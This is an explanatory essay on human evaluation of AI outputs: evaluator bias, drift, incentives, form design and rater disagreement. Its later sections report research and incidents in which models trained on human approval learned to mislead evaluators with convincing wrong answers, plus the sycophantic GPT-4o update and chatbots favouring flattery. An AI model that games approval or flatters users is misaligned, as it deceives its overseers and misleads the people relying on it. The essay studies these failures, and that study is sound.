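If we treat an unacceptable output as the target, these results predict that evaluators will approve a larger share of bad outputs when the model is good. Some of that is reasonable, because the best cut-off for rejecting an output also rises when bad outputs are rare.

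*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports the opposite pattern. Participants judged items one at a time without feedback. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue, and when threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the experiment closest to reviewing text, described by Harvard University (2018), participants assessed proposals for scientific studies that ranged from highly ethical to highly unethical. As the researchers reduced the share of unethical proposals, participants started to object to innocuous ones. People broadened their categories in this way even when the researchers warned them about it and paid them to resist it.

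*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) suggests that rarity can have opposite effects depending on what people know about the base rate. Someone who keeps answering "no" and hears that they are right can conclude that targets are rare. Without feedback, they might just as easily suspect that they are saying "no" too often, and loosen their definition of a target. In the paper's experiments, novices and medical professionals looked for abnormal blood cells while the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report an abnormal cell, though the change was smaller among the professionals. Without feedback, there was little or no change.

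The widening is the less reliable of the two effects. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 people classified images of skin lesions through a phone app. Without feedback, people became very slightly more willing to diagnose melanoma when it was rare, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* found widening in judgements about which symptoms count as mental illness, but the effects were small.

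The two effects would have very different consequences for a company tracking its model's approval rate. An evaluator with d′ = 1.5 and a cut-off of 0.75 approves half of the outputs of a model that is unacceptable half the time. Suppose the company then improves the model until only 10% of its outputs are unacceptable. The half-unit shift in the last row is illustrative, because no experiment has measured how large the shift would be.

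| What the evaluator does as bad outputs become rare | Cut-off | All outputs approved | Unacceptable outputs approved | Acceptable outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes more lenient, moving to the cut-off that maximises accuracy | 2.21 | 96% | 76% | 1% |
| Keeps the same cut-off | 0.75 | 72% | 23% | 23% |
| Widens the category of "unacceptable" by half a unit | 0.25 | 55% | 11% | 40% |

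With widening, the approval rate rises only from 50% to 55%, so the company could easily conclude that its work had achieved almost nothing. If evaluators grew more lenient instead, the approval rate would make a good model look nearly flawless.

It is hard to say which is likelier. "Acceptable" is a vague category and evaluators often get no feedback on individual labels, both of which favour widening. But evaluators may well know that the model is good, and Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which knowing the base rate made people report fewer targets, even without feedback. None of these experiments varied the share of bad outputs from an AI model, so applying either effect to chatbot answers is an inference. Keeping the mix of good and bad outputs steady still seems a reasonable precaution. Zamaraeva and colleagues did something similar when they kept some sentences from 2019, which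 almost never annoyed anyone, in their second batch.

### Order, fatigue and drift

Evaluators also react to what they have just read. One of the Estonian raters thought that after several subjective texts in a row they had started looking for signs of objectivity, and had scored the next text as more objective as a result. The ibuprofen answer that lacks a warning may likewise look fine after three answers that recommend dangerous doses, and careless after three excellent ones. If every evaluator sees the outputs in the same order, they will tend to make the same error at the same point, and a majority vote won't remove it. The order of the questions can matter too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when it followed a question about offensive language.

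Some effects outlast the task that caused them. In Wolfe's study, a round with feedback in which melanomas were rare made people more reluctant to diagnose melanoma in the next round, and one in which they were common made people more willing to. The time between rounds, which could be a day or more, had no significant effect. Rounds without feedback had almost no effect on the next one. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that novices who began with feedback remained reluctant to report abnormal cells throughout the next block of 120 trials, even though half of the cells in it were abnormal. A requester who trains evaluators on mostly acceptable outputs, confirming each answer, may therefore unintentionally teach them to be lenient.

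Concentration also fades. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) identifies nine annotators from a dataset of everyday images who passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. The paper selected these nine because of the decline, so we can't tell from them how common it is. It also cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of cancer-free cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Without knowing the share of cancers they caught at each time, we can't tell whether their sensitivity or their cut-off had changed.

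Slower drift in a reader's standards can look like a change in the material. One of Zamaraeva's two main readers found 5.6% of the 2026 sentences annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. Within each batch the rate was flat. The other reader reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase as the work went on. Both readers saw sentences from 2019 and 2026 in random order, so drift should have raised the rates for both years together, and the comparison between years is fairly safe. If a company collects labels on its old model in March and on its new one in June, drift between those months can bias the comparison.

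### Disagreement that follows people and topics

Much of the disagreement that remains after accounting for each evaluator's strictness and the occasion of judging follows a pattern. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) studied people labelling social media posts, a task closer to content moderation than to judging a chatbot. Participants applied the hate speech label more often to posts mentioning a social group they regarded as competent. The effect was small, roughly 3% more labels per unit of perceived competence, and the group's perceived warmth made no significant difference. Someone who labels this way is stricter about insults to some groups than to others, so no single cut-off describes their judgements.

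For chatbots, the best-known data on such patterns are in DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), which Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023. It contains 1,340 human-chatbot conversations, each with safety labels from dozens of raters, and more than a hundred in one part of the dataset. It also records the raters' gender, age group and ethnicity. Most datasets have only a few labels per item, too few to tell whether a disagreement reflects a difference between groups or just between the individuals who did the rating.

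Homan and colleagues analysed labels from 252 DICES raters and found that they varied with both the raters' backgrounds and the content of the conversation. Ethnicity and gender together had an effect that neither had alone, especially among South Asian and East Asian women. Raters of every ethnic group responded to how harmful a conversation was, but Indigenous and South Asian raters were particularly likely to report the harm. Two requesters who recruit from different groups could therefore get different safety labels for the same chatbot, even if every rater answered sincerely. These differences are averages, and a rater's group is a poor guide to how that person will label a given conversation.

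Researchers can also easily attribute variation to a person's background when it has other causes. *Who and What?* (2026), which relates labels for offensive language to features of the texts and the people labelling them, acknowledges that its analysis leaves out mood, short distractions, the order of items, and whether people would give the same label again. Without repeated labels, researchers can't tell a person's settled view from a passing reaction.

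### Error to remove or information to keep

Researchers disagree about what to do with this variation. The traditional approach treats it as error. It assumes that the guidelines define what is acceptable and that some evaluators get it wrong, so it collects more labels and takes the majority. This works well if the mistakes are independent. For example, three evaluators who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time.

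The opposing view is that many questions have no single answer for the majority to find. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) argues that it may be wrong to assume that text which might be hate speech has one label everyone would accept. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews other work that supports this view. Plank argued that researchers should often treat variation between labellers as information. Davani and colleagues showed that, on subjective tasks, models that preserve individual labellers' views can outperform models built on majority votes. Gordon and colleagues proposed "jury learning", which retains dissenting views that a single majority label would erase.

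When evaluators consistently disagree, majority voting tends to hide the minority's view. Suppose 30% of people would always reject a certain joke as demeaning and the rest would always approve it. A majority of three randomly chosen evaluators will approve it 78% of the time, and a majority of 101 will approve it practically every time. Adding evaluators makes the label more reliable, in the sense that another panel would give the same one, but less likely to reflect the objection.

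An important difference between disagreements is whether the people involved would accept some fact as settling the matter. An evaluator who approved the ibuprofen answer would presumably change their label after learning about blood thinners and rereading the guidelines, but nobody can point to a similar fact about the joke. Hidden repeats help a little, because a disagreement that disappears when people look again was probably noise.

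But a stable disagreement isn't always worth preserving. The evaluator who has never heard of the interaction will approve the answer every time. The people who overlooked insults to groups they thought less competent may also have been consistent, but few requesters would want a safety filter to copy them. Someone has to decide whose judgement the label should represent, and that can't be calculated from agreement statistics. Requesters can revisit the decision later only if they keep each evaluator's labels, not just the majority vote.

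Agreement can be misleading too. If evaluators' errors have variance σ² and any two evaluators' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n evaluators has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With independent errors, this shrinks towards zero as n grows. With a correlation of just 0.1, it never falls below a tenth of σ², however many people the requester hires. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that working conditions could produce such a correlation, and they have a plan for testing this but have not yet collected data. Evaluators who spend weeks on distressing material under the same pressures might all come to favour, say, emotionally intense replies, and checks based on agreement would not detect the shared bias.

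## How the design of the task changes the labels

In some labelling tools, evaluators must give a reason or a corrected version when they reject an output, but not when they approve one. The requester can use this extra information to fix the output. But it makes rejecting slower than approving, so an evaluator paid per label earns more by approving.

### When rejecting takes more work

Suppose an evaluator earns a 50-cent bonus for each correct label, and every rejection requires a correction that takes a minute. That minute is worth 30 cents to someone who could earn $18 an hour elsewhere. If they think the probability that an output is unacceptable is p, they can expect 50p − 30 cents from rejecting it and 50(1 − p) cents from approving it. They should reject only if p is above 80%. Without the correction, the threshold would be 50%.

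This moves the best cut-off from 0.75 to about 1.67 for an evaluator with d′ = 1.5 when half the outputs are unacceptable. The evaluator then approves 57% of the unacceptable outputs instead of 23%, and rejects 5% of the acceptable ones instead of 23%. If the correction took two minutes, the evaluator would earn most by approving everything, including outputs they were certain were bad. Some of these approvals are insincere if the requester asked evaluators to reject whatever was probably unacceptable.

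Survey researchers know a similar pattern, in which people who notice that "yes" leads to more questions start answering "no". Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether it also occurs when people check an AI's work. They showed 2,784 crowd workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which participants marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, so they controlled which were wrong and how.

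The experiment varied three things independently, which made eight groups. Half of the participants had to correct each figure they marked as wrong, and the rest only had to mark it. The first three statements were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the others. Half were told that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75 on top of a fee of £1.95. The researchers measured performance on the remaining seven tables, where four statements were wrong and three were correct.

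People who had to supply corrections rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and this small difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent. The paper's abstract states that required corrections reduced engagement and led people to accept more wrong suggestions, but it omits that accuracy didn't fall. Required corrections seem to have made people more willing to accept figures without much changing their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. One difficult item may have raised accuracy among people who had to supply corrections. Only 21% of participants correctly accepted a figure from BlackBerry's report, and anything that discourages rejection improves accuracy on an item like that.

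Neither the early errors nor the bonus had a reliable effect on later labels. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. An average participant could expect to earn 7.5 pence from the bonus, less than 4% of the fee, so the result is weak evidence about larger bonuses or bonuses that everyone can win.

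Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 44% of them had answered a survey about these attitudes a week earlier, and those with favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so at least part of the difference came from their stricter standard for approval. More than half of the scored statements were wrong, which favoured people who rejected more often, so sceptics might lose their advantage when checking a model that is usually right.

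How often participants caught an error depended most on the kind of error. They caught about 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for a valid figure, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

Requesters have a few ways to make approving and rejecting take equal effort. Beck and colleagues recommend that one group of people judge the outputs and another correct the rejected ones, so two people must read each rejected output. Another option is to ask for further work after either verdict, which takes longer but means that evaluators can't avoid the work by choosing a particular answer. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people judge records of AI agents operating computers. After "success", evaluators scored how efficient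 the agent had been and how well its actions matched the task. After "fail", they chose the types of error responsible.

### Wording and layout

The arrangement of questions on the screen can also affect the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* tested this by randomly assigning 917 people to five layouts in which they labelled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language.

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
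|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen, tick all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The single screen needs the fewest clicks, and *Annotation Sensitivity* describes it as probably the most common layout in practice. It also produced the fewest labels of each kind. The tweets were identical across layouts, so the layout changed how readily people applied the labels. There is no known correct answer for each tweet, so we can't tell whether the layout also changed how well people told the tweets apart.

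For hate speech, the majority labels from different layouts matched only moderately. Some of the mismatch would have appeared even with identical screens, because different people worked on each layout and each tweet got just three labels. The effect on trained models was modest. Classifiers trained on the single-screen labels scored 77% at detecting offensive language, and those trained on labels from the other layouts scored 79–80%. When comparing two models, it is safest for a requester to keep the layout fixed, which can be done at no extra cost.

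Guidelines can also change the question by telling evaluators whose point of view to take. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) cites experiments on labelling emotions in text, in which the perspective specified in the guidelines affected both the quality of the labels and how often people chose each one. The same evaluator might honestly approve the ibuprofen answer when asked "Would you be satisfied with this?" and honestly reject it when asked "Is this safe for any patient who might read it?"

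Evaluators often have to guess what the labels are for. According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), a review of assumptions about human labelling, more than two-thirds of annotators in one study believed that knowing the purpose of the task would help them. It would at least help them decide how strict to be. Someone who knows that their labels will train a medical chatbot can better judge how bad it is to approve an answer without a warning. A requester can explain the purpose in a sentence or two.

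### One verdict or several questions

The requester could ask whether the dose in the ibuprofen answer is right, whether the answer includes the serious warnings, and whether it says when to see a doctor, rather than only whether it is acceptable. An evaluator who would have overlooked the missing warnings now has to look for them. This should improve their sensitivity to that fault, provided they know which warnings are serious. The extra questions take time, though, and the requester has to anticipate the faults that matter.

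The requester must also decide how to turn the answers into a verdict, and this choice can make approval much easier or harder. Suppose an output is rejected if the evaluator reports a fault on any question, and the evaluator wrongly reports a fault on 10% of the questions about acceptable outputs. If those mistakes are independent, this rule rejects 27% of acceptable outputs when there are three questions and 65% when there are ten.

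People also answer questions about individual features differently when they know a verdict depends on their answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (*Judging facts, judging norms*, 2023) wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group didn't see the rule and said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. The other group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each of the four sets contained 2,000 items, and twenty people from each group judged every item.

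The two methods should logically give the same result, but the questions about features produced more violations. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Giving the first group more context didn't close the gap. The rule for combining answers didn't fully explain it either, because people who knew the rule were less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the item the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone, which in our terms means moving the bar because the stakes have changed.

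Participants' verdicts did not differ significantly between questions about "violation" and questions about "compliance", or between giving the verdict before the reasons and giving it after. Models trained on answers to the feature questions were less accurate at predicting people's direct verdicts than models trained on those verdicts. The drop in accuracy was as large as that from mislabelling 20–40% of the training data. This comparison treats the direct verdicts as correct, and a requester who cares more about the written rule might disagree.

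The best evidence for separate criteria comes from reward models. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took comments that more than 7,000 people had written about AI responses and used a language model to turn them into yes-or-no statements, such as "accuracy of information: yes". The commenters did not give these yes-or-no answers themselves, but volunteers who checked a sample of the answers agreed with 89% of them. The researchers dropped the 13.8% of criteria that a response met only "partially". They then kept only criteria that matched something in every other annotator's comments, which cut about 1.2 million statements to 100,000.

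They then trained three reward models on similar data and tested how often each scored the better of two answers higher.

| Training labels | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Many yes-or-no criteria | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| One yes-or-no verdict on helpfulness | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Choices between pairs of answers | 78.5% | 68.9% |

Wang and colleagues gave the first model the criterion that best suited each category of question. When they gave it "accuracy of information" every time, its scores fell to 81.9% on RM-Bench and 70.9% on JudgeBench, and it then beat the single-verdict model only on RM-Bench. Part of the benefit therefore came from matching the criterion to the category of question.

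Detailed criteria can also cause problems. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe how researchers who classified television programmes by violence focused so hard on getting labellers to agree that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as a crime series, *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have accepted the grouping the labellers agreed on. Kraus and Kroll advise against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, reached a similar view when they had crowd workers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Workers found detailed definitions frustrating and still weren't sure where some pages belonged, so the researchers switched to short instructions and plainly named categories.

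### When both answers are reasonable

Some outputs are acceptable under one sensible reading of the guidelines and unacceptable under another. If the only options are "approve" and "reject", an evaluator who sees both readings has to pick one, and the label won't show that the other choice was also reasonable.

Suppose 60 of 100 evaluators approve an answer and 40 reject it. They might all have firm views. Or 45 might be sure that it is acceptable and 25 sure that it isn't, while the other 30 think the guidelines allow either label and split evenly. The requester would see the same totals in both cases. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues prove that even unlimited forced choices cannot distinguish these cases unless the instructions say what to do when more than one answer is reasonable. They recommend adding a "maybe"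 option, defined as meaning that both labels are reasonable. Where this isn't possible, evaluators can select every answer they consider reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues studied how forced choices affect the selection of an AI judge, a model that rates outputs in place of people. Requesters usually pick the judge that agrees most with human labels. Across 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models, picking by agreement with forced choices sometimes led to a judge that performed 30% worse than the one chosen by the researchers' method. The 30% is an estimate of how bad the problem could be, because the researchers modelled the full sets of answers that people would have accepted instead of collecting them. They tried different assumptions about how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other.

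A middle option also lets evaluators avoid hard decisions. Kutlu and colleagues left it out for this reason, and the AI judges in *UXBench* used theirs for many difficult bad cases. If "maybe" pays as much as the other answers, someone who doesn't want to read can choose it every time. A middle option can also mix up two kinds of doubt. An evaluator who doesn't know whether ibuprofen interacts with blood thinners needs an expert, while one who can't tell whether the guidelines require the warning needs clearer guidelines. Separate options for "I don't know" and "the guidelines allow either answer" would distinguish the two.

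Both options let evaluators answer sincerely where a forced choice would make them guess, but they don't make anyone better at spotting faults. Someone also has to decide what to do with the doubtful outputs. Selecting several answers may take more thought, and so cost more per label.

### Labels, ratings and comparisons

When an evaluator chooses the better of two outputs, their strictness doesn't matter, because they only decide which one seems less faulty. The evaluator with d′ = 1.5 picks the acceptable output from a mixed pair 86% of the time. If the same evaluator judged outputs singly and half were unacceptable, they would be right at most 77% of the time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing changes to prompts, cites earlier work in which evaluators often agreed more on comparisons than on absolute scores.

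An evaluator comparing two answers about ibuprofen has to prefer one even if both lack a necessary warning, so the requester doesn't learn that both are unacceptable. A reward model trained on comparisons has the same problem because, as Wang and colleagues note, its score for an answer is meaningful only relative to its scores for other answers to the same prompt. Comparisons also require extra reading, and the order of the two outputs can matter. One AI judge that Wang and colleagues tested was right 77% of the time when the better answer came first and 65% when it came second, though order may affect people differently.

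A rating scale captures more of an evaluator's graded judgement, but it is harder to get different people to use it the same way. Wang and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for narrow criteria, since "concise" and "very concise" are hard to tell apart. Kutlu and colleagues compromised with four categories, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant", which they could later merge into a yes or no. A requester who collects ratings like these can change the threshold for approval later without collecting new labels, but evaluators have a slightly harder question to answer.

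The same judge can give conflicting judgements in different formats. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that AI judges' scores for individual answers sometimes conflicted with their choices between pairs. Changing the format does little to make evaluators answer sincerely, since they can click at random on a scale or a pair as easily as on a yes-or-no question.

### Reasons for both verdicts

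Asking for a reason only after a rejection discourages rejection, but asking for one after every verdict can make evaluators more careful. Kutlu and colleagues collected five judgements of each of 700 web pages without requiring a reason, and five more that required workers to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their verdict. Accuracy rose from 65% to 80% for individual judgements when workers had to provide the excerpt, and from 84% to 92% for majority votes of five. The researchers did not use the excerpts when calculating these figures.

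The accuracy figures don't show whether workers got better at telling relevant pages from irrelevant ones or changed how readily they called a page relevant. But relevant and irrelevant pages were almost equally common, so the second change alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain. Having to find evidence probably made workers read more of the page. It may also have driven away those who didn't want to read, since both versions paid the same.

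Kutlu and colleagues found that the extra time almost disappeared with practice. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without it. In an earlier study of film reviews, however, marking the supporting words doubled the time. Evaluators of chatbot answers can quote an error such as a dangerous dose, but they have nothing to quote when an answer leaves out a warning. If the form accepts only excerpts, omissions are therefore harder to report than other faults. A short written explanation avoids this problem but takes longer to check.

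Explanations can also expose people who aren't doing the task. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), which looked for errors in existing datasets, asked crowd workers for a yes-or-no label, a confidence rating and a short explanation. The researchers read all 2,363 submissions and rejected 49.2% of them, often because the explanation was meaningless or obviously copied. Every worker had an approval rate of at least 97% on past tasks, so past approval was a poor guide to effort. Evaluators can still invent a plausible reason or get one from a chatbot, though the researchers disabled copying on the page to make using a chatbot harder.

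### Judging alone before discussing

Discussion can improve a label. For example, an evaluator who knows about blood thinners can point out a fault that the others missed. But people who hear a colleague's opinion first may adopt it, and someone who fears looking careless may hide a disagreement. Collecting private labels before any discussion protects evaluators' honest judgements and preserves a record of who disagreed.

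Sun and colleagues had three people label each agent's run independently, and a unanimous verdict was final. When the three disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and decided. The work, including a later recheck of difficult cases, took about 800 hours for 1,019 finished items, or 47 minutes each.

This procedure sends only disagreements to the reviewers. If each evaluator independently misses 30% of omissions, all three will miss about 3%, and they will disagree on about 63%, which will go to review. But if none of them has heard of the interaction, all three will approve the ibuprofen answer and nobody will look at it again. A requester could catch some of these cases by also sending a random sample of unanimous approvals to an expert.

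Kutlu and colleagues tried a cheaper sequence, in which a second person saw the first worker's verdict and excerpt, then confirmed or changed the verdict. Accuracy was 85%, compared with 80% for one worker who supplied an excerpt. With four reviewers and a majority vote, accuracy reached 96%, compared with 92% for five independent workers. Sharing a label with its evidence can therefore help. The reviewers also agreed with each other more than independent workers did, but this is weaker evidence of quality because they had all seen the same first verdict.

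Even recording a private opinion can change what people later decide. Balagopalan and colleagues describe an experiment in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had estimated, before deliberating, how likely it was that the defendant had committed the act. If a requester adds a private vote, the final labels may therefore not be comparable with those from an earlier process.

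### How much time evaluators have

A strict time limit can prevent even a conscientious evaluator from checking a claim, which lowers their sensitivity. It can also make them rely more on a suggestion they have already seen. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which people relied more on an initial AI suggestion when they had less time to decide.

People don't always use a generous time limit. The workers in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* had six minutes per task but took 2 minutes 20 seconds on average. Accepted submissions took about three minutes, which implies that the rejected ones took roughly a minute and 40 seconds. Speed is a warning sign, but an experienced evaluator may also be fast. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, where evaluators can ask questions, and short sessions to limit fatigue. Practice rounds cost money before evaluators produce any usable labels.

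In the emissions experiment, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. Once the researchers accounted for other characteristics, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Participants chose their own pace, so the difference may reflect the kind of people who work slowly rather than the extra time. A requester could test whether more time helps its own evaluators by randomly assigning them different time limits on the same known-answer questions and comparing d′. At $18 an hour, each extra minute per label adds $300 to the cost of a thousand labels.

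## Sincere approval of outputs that are wrong

An evaluator with a well-designed form, plenty of time and every reason to be honest can still approve the ibuprofen answer because they don't know that the drug interacts with blood thinners. As long as they think the answer is acceptable, they will expect approving it to give them the best chance of earning a bonus for correct labels, however large the bonus is. Higher pay might persuade them to look the drug up, but someone who sees nothing wrong with an answer has little idea what to look for. The developer will then use their sincere but incorrect label to train the next version of the model.

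### What training on approvals leaves behind

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers about medicines. Evaluators approve 90% of the acceptable ones, 10% of those that state a wrong dose, and 90% of those that leave out a serious warning. The developer keeps the approved answers and trains the model to write more like them, which is a simplified version of RLHF.

| | Answers written | Answers approved and kept |
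|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 700 | 630 |
| Wrong dose | 200 | 20 |
| Missing warning | 100 | 90 |

The share of unacceptable answers falls from 30% to 15%, so the model has improved. But if the same evaluators label a fresh batch with this new mix, they will approve 75% of the unacceptable answers, up from 37%, and their d′ will drop from 1.62 to 0.59. The evaluators are as skilled as before, but most of the faults they could see are gone. The false approval rate can therefore rise after training even when the model has improved.

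The model can also get worse. Suppose evaluators find warnings tedious and approve only 80% of complete answers, while still approving 90% of those without warnings. Each round of selection then raises the ratio of answers without warnings to complete answers by an eighth. The ratio starts at one to seven and reaches about one to two after ten rounds. Every label here is sincere, so paying evaluators for honesty would not change these numbers.

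### Approval rises and correctness does not

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration with human evaluators. In a reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers hired through Upwork had three minutes to judge each output. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which was too long to read in full in that time. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

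| Task | Change in approval | Wrong labels, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier or harder questions can't explain the increase. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

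The evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The researchers counted anything above 50% as approval and everything else, including an undecided 50%, as rejection. In the programming task, the extra false approvals came mainly at 75% confidence, so a higher threshold would have counted most of them as rejections. In the reading task, evaluators approved more wrong answers with complete confidence.

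Low effort is an unlikely explanation. Evaluators in the reading task used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

They also had a financial reason to get the verdict right. In the reading task, a correct judgement earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. In the programming task, a verdict given at full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if incorrect, one given at 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if incorrect, and an undecided answer earned $2. Someone who thought a program 60% likely to be right could expect $5.80 from claiming certainty and $3.20 from reporting 75%. The scheme thus rewarded people for giving an honest verdict but also for overstating their confidence in it, and Wen and colleagues warn against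 treating the confidence figures as probabilities.

The programming task shows how training can produce wrong outputs that pass people's checks. Evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. After training, some incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests, down from 58% before training. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, which led evaluators to rely on their tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the model improved and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

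### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the software cut each story off after 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer had enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The language model could rarely find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one, so training could do little except make the arguments sound better.

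The critics then repeated the training with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but took out the text that had originally been missing, accuracy hardly rose above chance, which suggests that access to the full stories accounted for most of the improvement.

They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had a milder form of the same problem, because the software cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions. In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened descriptions explained most of the programming result.

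In the forum version, the original team replies that many companies have to shorten texts during training, even if the largest laboratories don't. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate evaluators who have no time to check a long source. They stand by their claim, but accept that people may disagree about whether the misleading behaviour was unintended.

The critique seriously weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give the reward model the information it needs. But it fits the underlying argument well, because training produced more convincing answers when the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and more correct answers when it could. The human results still need explaining, because the evaluators had the passage in front of them and approved the wrong answers anyway. Chandna and colleagues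 didn't test how convincing people found the 28% of answers that were still wrong after the corrected training. The medicine example suggests that these would be harder to catch than the original errors.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on other tasks. More than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating after training, a 48% increase. Misleading language also became more common, including weasel words, unverified claims and literally true statements that give a false impression.

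### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues say the general risk is real and has already appeared in products trained on user feedback. The best-known example is the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI says each change looked beneficial when tested alone, but believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

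OpenAI describes this as an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It saw cases where memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly. We therefore can't tell from this account how much of the increase in flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

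Trials like this one measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had just been added to the model's training. If users enjoy being flattered, flattery raises the model's reward in training and then its score in the trial. The testers' unease was harder to quantify, but they judged the model against the company's written principles for its behaviour, so they could catch a fault that users liked.

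### When users click

Meta had related problems with clicks while developing AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and reacted only to the concrete answer that followed. Models trained to predict a thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when flattery and phrases like "have a good night" are common.

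The share of positive clicks varied greatly by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose 80% of clicks on role-play are positive but only 40% of those on images, and each activity receives half of the clicks. A model that uses only the activity, and ignores the quality of the reply, will predict 70% of clicks correctly. Nie and colleagues also found that their models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. A good reply after a frustrating exchange may get a thumbs-down because of the replies before it.

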